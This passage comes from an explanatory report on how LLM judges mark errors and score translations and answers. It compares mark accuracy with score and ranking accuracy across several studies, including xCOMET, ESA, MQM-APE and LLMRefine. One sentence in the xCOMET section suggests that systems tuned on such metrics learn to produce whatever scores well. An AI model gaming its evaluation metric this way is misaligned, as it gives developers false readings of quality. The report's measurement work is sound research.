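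### What more care cannot settle

Some disagreements disappear once the error is pointed out. One medical answer listed ulcerative colitis, along with Crohn's disease, as a cause of greasy stools. An expert saw nothing wrong until GPT-5 commented that colitis affects only the colon and typically does not cause greasy stools. The expert then wrote, "I was initially wrong", and called the error major.

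Another answer stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker found no evidence for this and treated it as a fabrication, while a medical expert considered it correct. Better sources might settle the disagreement. If not, the two would have to agree on whether a plausible claim without published support counts as an error, which a closer reading of the answer would not resolve.

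Even careful annotators disagree on some errors. Riley and colleagues' annotators had a character-level F1 of 0.31 to 0.35, which rose to 0.36 to 0.39 after both sides revised their marks. Popov and colleagues' translators found 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators marked, and the evaluators found 52% of those the translators marked. When two reviewers checked the same medical section, the experts disagreed in 19% of cases and the fact-checkers in 33%. These sections were already disputed, so the rates for ordinary sections would probably be lower.

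Disagreement about minor matters seems the hardest to remove. In *JuICE*, American annotators rated about half of their marks as low importance, and a second annotator accepted 64% of all their marks. For answers in Bengali, only 17% of the marks were rated low importance, and the second annotator accepted 87% of all marks.

RATE's lowest severity level is partly meant for arguable errors, but the translators used it for only 7% of their marks, far less than the share of their marks that the in-house evaluators did not find. Annotators may not know which of their marks others would dispute, so a developer needs several reviewers to find the arguable ones.

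Having reviewers check the marks that don't match the reference gives a fairer measure of a judge's precision. Suppose a judge makes 100 marks and 40 match the reference, which gives a precision of 0.40. Several reviewers check the other 60 and agree that 30 are real errors and 18 are false alarms, but remain divided over 12. The judge's precision is then between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on how the 12 are counted.

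## Whether the score is sound when the marked errors are not

Suppose two judges grade the Moon answer. Judge A marks the five real errors, for 13 points. Judge B marks only correct statements. It labels two of them major errors (that the crescent appears in the western sky and that the full moon rises around sunset) and three of them minor errors (the definitions of waxing, waning and gibbous), which also adds up to 13 points. With a cap of 25, both judges give the answer 0.48, though their marks don't overlap. B's score is right by accident, and anyone who used B's marks to correct the answer would spoil five correct statements and leave the error about Earth's shadow in place.

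The score can also be wrong when every marked error is real. If an answer contained ten errors worth 26 points in total, two careful judges could each correctly mark a different five worth 13 points, and both totals would be half of what they should be.

A test of an LLM judge can therefore support three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The marks are right | People check the marks and look for missed errors | Someone who corrects the answer |
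| The score is right | Scores for single answers agree with those of careful human graders | Someone who accepts or rejects one answer |
| The ranking is right | Average scores put models in the same order as human graders do | A developer who chooses between models |

Evidence for one claim may be of little use in judging the others. For instance, a judge that doubles every penalty gives wrong scores but still ranks models correctly.

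### Marks and scores on the same texts

*Beyond Prompts* tested marks and scores on 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations. Three professional linguists marked every translation, and the marks of two of them served as the reference. F1 counts two marks as a match if they share at least one character. Ranking accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs in which the judge's marks and the reference marks ranked the same translation higher. It tests the scores of single texts, not the ranking of translation systems.

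| Judge | F1 | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The third linguist | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Kocmi and Federmann's prompt | 27.0 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 39.3 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt with two worked examples | 44.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2, Kocmi and Federmann's prompt with the same two examples | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.1, short prompt with the same two examples | 48.5 | 61.0 |
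| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt with the same two examples | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| Three models, marks merged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The detailed prompt, which defines each kind of error and gives short examples, raised F1 by 12 points over Kocmi and Federmann's prompt. Its ranking accuracy was four points lower. That difference is only 12 of the 300 pairs and could be chance, but marking errors much better clearly did not make the ranking much better.

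Two complete worked examples improved both F1 and the ranking. The researchers chose them to cover most kinds and severities of error, and several linguists had agreed on the marks. Examples taken from WMT's own annotations lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, but the ranking generally improved wherever the examples came from.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the clearest case. Their F1 scores differ by less than one point, but Gemini ranked 41 more pairs correctly, which is too many to put down to chance. Showing Gemini 3 Flash both translations in one request raised its ranking accuracy from 68.0 to 73.3 but lowered its F1 from 43.4 to about 40.5.

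Merging the marks of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the highest F1, well above the third linguist's, but the linguist still ranked more pairs correctly. Part of the models' lead in F1 comes from the lenient matching rule. When the researchers gave only partial credit for partial overlap, single models' precision fell by 14 to 20 points and the linguist's by about 6, because the models' marks often extended beyond the error.

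A judge can mark the right errors and still produce a poor score if it misjudges their severity. GPT-5.4 marked 74.7% of the errors that the linguists considered major, but marked only 61.3% of them at level 3 of 5 or higher. The errors it marked at a lower level, about 13% of all major ones, would each add one point or nothing to the penalty total instead of five. The third linguist showed a similar drop, from 65.3% to 54.0%.

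In a smaller test on English-to-Chinese translations, the prompt with the highest F1 (21.7) had the lowest ranking accuracy (36.0). Kocmi and Federmann's prompt had the highest ranking accuracy (50.7), with an F1 of 18.5. The test had only 150 pairs and the human marks were sparse, so the exact order of the prompts means little.

### What averaging hides

The same prompt looked far better in preliminary results from the 2023 WMT competition, where Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-4 judge put 96.5% of the pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators did. This figure is for whole systems, whose scores are averages over many texts, and the model, languages and translations were also different.

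Averaging scores over many answers reduces the effect of random mistakes. Suppose one AI model's answers deserve 2 penalty points fewer than another's on every question, but the judge's total for each answer is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 points. On a single question, the judge scores the better model's answer higher only about 57% of the time. Averaged over 100 questions, its scores put the better model first about 96% of the time, even though the judge is no more reliable on any one answer.

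A measure can therefore rank systems accurately with only a weak signal from each text, and that signal doesn't have to come from marked errors. BLEU, an old measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, marks no errors but reached 85.9% in the same competition. On the WMT 2022 data, GPT-4 reached 89.4% when it marked errors and 87.6% when Kocmi and Federmann asked it only for a score. Marking errors added less than two points to the accuracy of the ranking, though the marks may be useful to readers.

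Kocmi and Federmann also accidentally tested how much bad marks matter. An earlier version of their prompt included the category "locale convention", for things such as date and currency formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo used it for 32% of its roughly 2.5 million marks. In one case it marked the word "euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these marks disappeared and the rest moved to other categories. Ranking accuracy hardly changed over 15 languages (78.6% before and 78.4% after), but on the WMT 2022 data it fell from 89.8% to 86.5%, so the suspicious marks had apparently helped there.

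Nobody counted how many marks were wrong, and some may have flagged real problems under the wrong name. Even so, a developer looking only at the ranking would have had no reason to remove the category.

### Mistakes that do not average out

If a judge consistently makes the same kind of mistake more often with one system than with another, a larger test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. *In the Blind* found signs of this in xCOMET. On WMT 2025 translations in seven language pairs, xCOMET made 6.77 marks per paragraph, while a human annotator made 0.72. It also called errors major or critical that humans considered minor.

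xCOMET made about 9 times as many marks as humans overall and around 40 times as many in Chinese and Japanese. This can distort a ranking because the factor is not the same for every text. The number of xCOMET's marks correlated at only −0.14 with the human scores, compared with −0.69 for the number of human marks. (The correlations are negative because more errors mean a lower score.) The human marks have an advantage in this comparison because the same people also chose the scores. Human annotators also miss errors, so some of xCOMET's extra marks may be correct. Still, a correlation of −0.14 is too weak to justify judging a translation by its number of xCOMET marks.

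The researchers needed one good translation for each of 3,277 documents and compared several ways of choosing it from a pool of machine translations. xCOMET marked almost the same number of errors in two of the resulting collections, 27,725 and 27,815. According to a language-identification program, 131 documents in the first collection were in the wrong language, and none in the second. Many of these were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. Such a translation is useless to its reader but gets few marks, and adding more documents would not correct this flaw in the count.

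Averaging also did little to improve the accuracy of xCOMET's overall scores, which depend only partly on its marks. The scores were higher for the better of two single translations 55.9% of the time. For whole systems, their rank correlation with human scores was 0.12, which means about 56% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. If xCOMET's mistakes were random, averaging over roughly a hundred paragraphs per system should have ranked the systems much more accurately. The reason may be that developers tune their translation systems with measures like xCOMET, and the systems learn to produce whatever scores well.

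### Scores that the grader chooses

Whoever marks the errors can also choose the score, as in ESA, instead of having it computed from the marks. Kocmi and colleagues tested whether chosen scores are better than computed ones by comparing both with scores from WMT's separate MQM annotation of the same English-to-German translations. For one group of annotators, the chosen scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.227 with the MQM scores, compared with 0.170 for scores computed from the same annotators' marks. For a second group, the figures were 0.250 and 0.236. The result is more convincing because the MQM scores were themselves computed from marks, which might have favored the computed scores.

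The first group averaged only 0.45 marks per segment, so at least 55% of the segments had none. The formula gave all of these the same perfect score, while an annotator could still give one of them 95 and another 70. The second group made about twice as many marks, and the scores annotators chose had almost no advantage over the formula's. Letting annotators choose a score probably helps most when the marking is incomplete.

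The earlier test with garbled passages supports this, because unaided ESA annotators marked the damage 56% of the time but lowered the score 86% of the time. Kocmi and colleagues found almost no gap (76% and 78%) for MQM annotators, whose scores came from the formula. People can evidently take an error into account without marking it, which improves the score but does not help a reader who wants to know what is wrong with the text.

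Human graders, like LLM judges, can produce a sound ranking of systems from a very incomplete list of errors. With ESA, they put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's MQM annotation, although their marks covered only 29% of the errors in that annotation.

*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) applies the same idea to LLM judges. Five open models each mark the errors in a text, rate each error's severity from 1 to 5, and then grade the text from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent". The final score is the average of the five grades. A sixth model merges the marks into one list for the reader, but this list doesn't affect the score. If the sixth model dropped the error about Earth's shadow, the Moon answer's score would stay the same.

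On the factual accuracy of news summaries, the scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human judgements, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 when asked for a score alone. Five experts checked the marks on 40 basketball reports. They found a real error in 83% of the marked passages and a correct explanation for 63% of the marks. The experts checked only what the models had marked, so these percentages don't show how many errors the models missed. The percentages also come from different texts than the correlations.

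Kartáč and colleagues then trained a single small model to imitate the five large ones. Only 72% of its marks were on real errors, and 39% of its explanations were correct. The quality of its summary scores fell much less, with a correlation of 0.65. A developer who tested only the scores would hardly notice that most of the explanations were not correct.

In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, Gemini 3 Flash marked errors on 180 pages of an official English translation and gave each page a score. The rank correlation between these scores and penalties computed from the marked errors with fixed weights was 0.76 when the judge saw only the text and 0.72 when it also saw the Japanese page. Because one model produced both the marks and the scores, the correlations show that it was fairly consistent with itself, without showing that the marks or the scores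 were correct.

The marks were much less stable than the scores. According to a rough matching program, only 52% of the marks the judge made from the text alone reappeared when it was also given the page, while the average score moved only from 89.8 to 91.9. This resembles the case of judges A and B, except that here both sets of marks may be largely right. Six students compared the two sets on 40 pages where they differed, had no consistent preference, and rated each set valid in about 70% of their judgements. If two sets of valid marks overlap only in part, each omits errors that the other includes, and a penalty total based on either will be too low.

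### Correcting the marked errors

Another way to test a mark is to correct the marked error and check whether the text improves. *MQM-APE* uses this test to filter a judge's marks. The judge lists the errors in a translation. For each error, the same model writes a version with only that error corrected, then compares it with the original translation twice to reduce the effect of presentation order. The mark stays only if the model rates the corrected version as better. A program computes the score from the remaining marks.

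If a judge wrongly marked the definition of "gibbous" in the Moon answer, the proposed correction would replace a true statement with a false one. With luck, the model would prefer the original, and the wrong mark would be removed. Deleting the Apollo sentence would improve the answer, so the mark on it would stay.

The filter improved the ranking of systems for seven of the eight open models in the study. Precision, counted in words, rose by much less. These are three of the models:

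| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Ranking of systems before | Ranking of systems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 83.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 9.9 | 10.3 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Tower 13B | 21.2 | 21.4 | 83.6 | 85.0 |

Mixtral 8x22B ranked systems more accurately than the other seven judges, with 88.3% accuracy, yet human annotators had not marked about 90% of the words it marked, even after filtering. Some of these may be errors that the annotators missed. Tower 13B was twice as precise but ranked systems less accurately.

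The test by correction selects marks that carry information about quality. The better scores did not come simply from having fewer marks, because the scores for single texts became worse when the researchers discarded marks at random. However, the small gains in precision suggest that many of the surviving marks are still incorrect.

One weakness is that the same model marks the errors, corrects them and makes the comparison. Suppose an answer correctly states that the Moon's phases repeat every 29.5 days, but the judge believes the figure is 27.3 days, the time the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. It marks the correct number, replaces it with the wrong one and prefers the result, so the false mark is kept. Using CometKiwi, a separate measure of translation quality, for the comparison gave similar results for most models, but the marks and corrections still came from the same model.

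A correction may also fail either because the mark was false or because the model repaired a real error badly. The filter discarded mostly minor errors, perhaps because correcting them makes too little difference for the model to detect. The filter can only remove marks, so an error that the judge missed at the start, such as the missing eclipse explanation, stays unmarked.

### Using the marks to revise an answer

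*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether error marks help a model revise its own text. A model trained on human annotations marked the errors, and Google's PaLM 2 then used the marks to rewrite its text. One test used 948 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that need long answers. The error model, trained on the error annotations that Wu and colleagues collected for QA-Feedback, marked errors in 937 of PaLM 2's answers.

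The revision raised the average ROUGE-L score from 17.6 to 26.1. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with a reference answer. The gain is large, but not all of it came from the marks:

| What PaLM 2 received | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No request to revise | 17.6 |
| A request to improve the answer | 19.2 |
| A notice that the answer contained an error | 21.6 |
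| A score computed from the marks | 21.9 |
| The marks, with the kinds of error | 26.1 |

About half of the gain remained when PaLM 2 was given only the score. A notice that the answer contained an error worked better than a general request, even though nearly every answer got the notice and it therefore contained almost no information about the individual answer. Some of the improvement must come from how the request is worded. The marks added a further 4.2 points over the score alone, which is good evidence that they contained useful information.

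The gain does not show that the marks were in the right place, because a misplaced mark can also lead to an answer that is closer to the reference in length or content. A stronger test would put the same number of marks on random passages and measure how much of the gain remains. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of truth. Changing "29.5 days" to "28.5 days" removes at most one matching word, so a revision could add false statements and still score higher. The count of 937 flagged answers does not by itself show that the judge is accurate, because a judge that objected to every answer would have flagged all 948.

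For translations, Xu and colleagues could compare the marks with human ones. The overlap was low, with a character-level F1 of 0.24 for English to German and 0.30 for Chinese to English. Yet revisions based on these marks gained 2.2 and 2.8 points on an automatic quality scale, within 0.2 to 0.3 points of revisions based on human marks. Perhaps the error model found real errors that the annotators had missed or marked elsewhere. Or a capable model may need only a rough hint to find the actual error. In that case, marks good enough for revising a text could still be too inaccurate for a penalty total.

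Professional annotators also compared the revised English-to-German translations with the originals, using only texts in which the error model had found errors. They preferred the revision in 38% of cases and the original in 16%, with no preference in the rest. The revisions were therefore better by human judgment as well as by an automatic measure. The lead was much smaller, 33% to 27%, over revisions for which PaLM 2 had received only the score.
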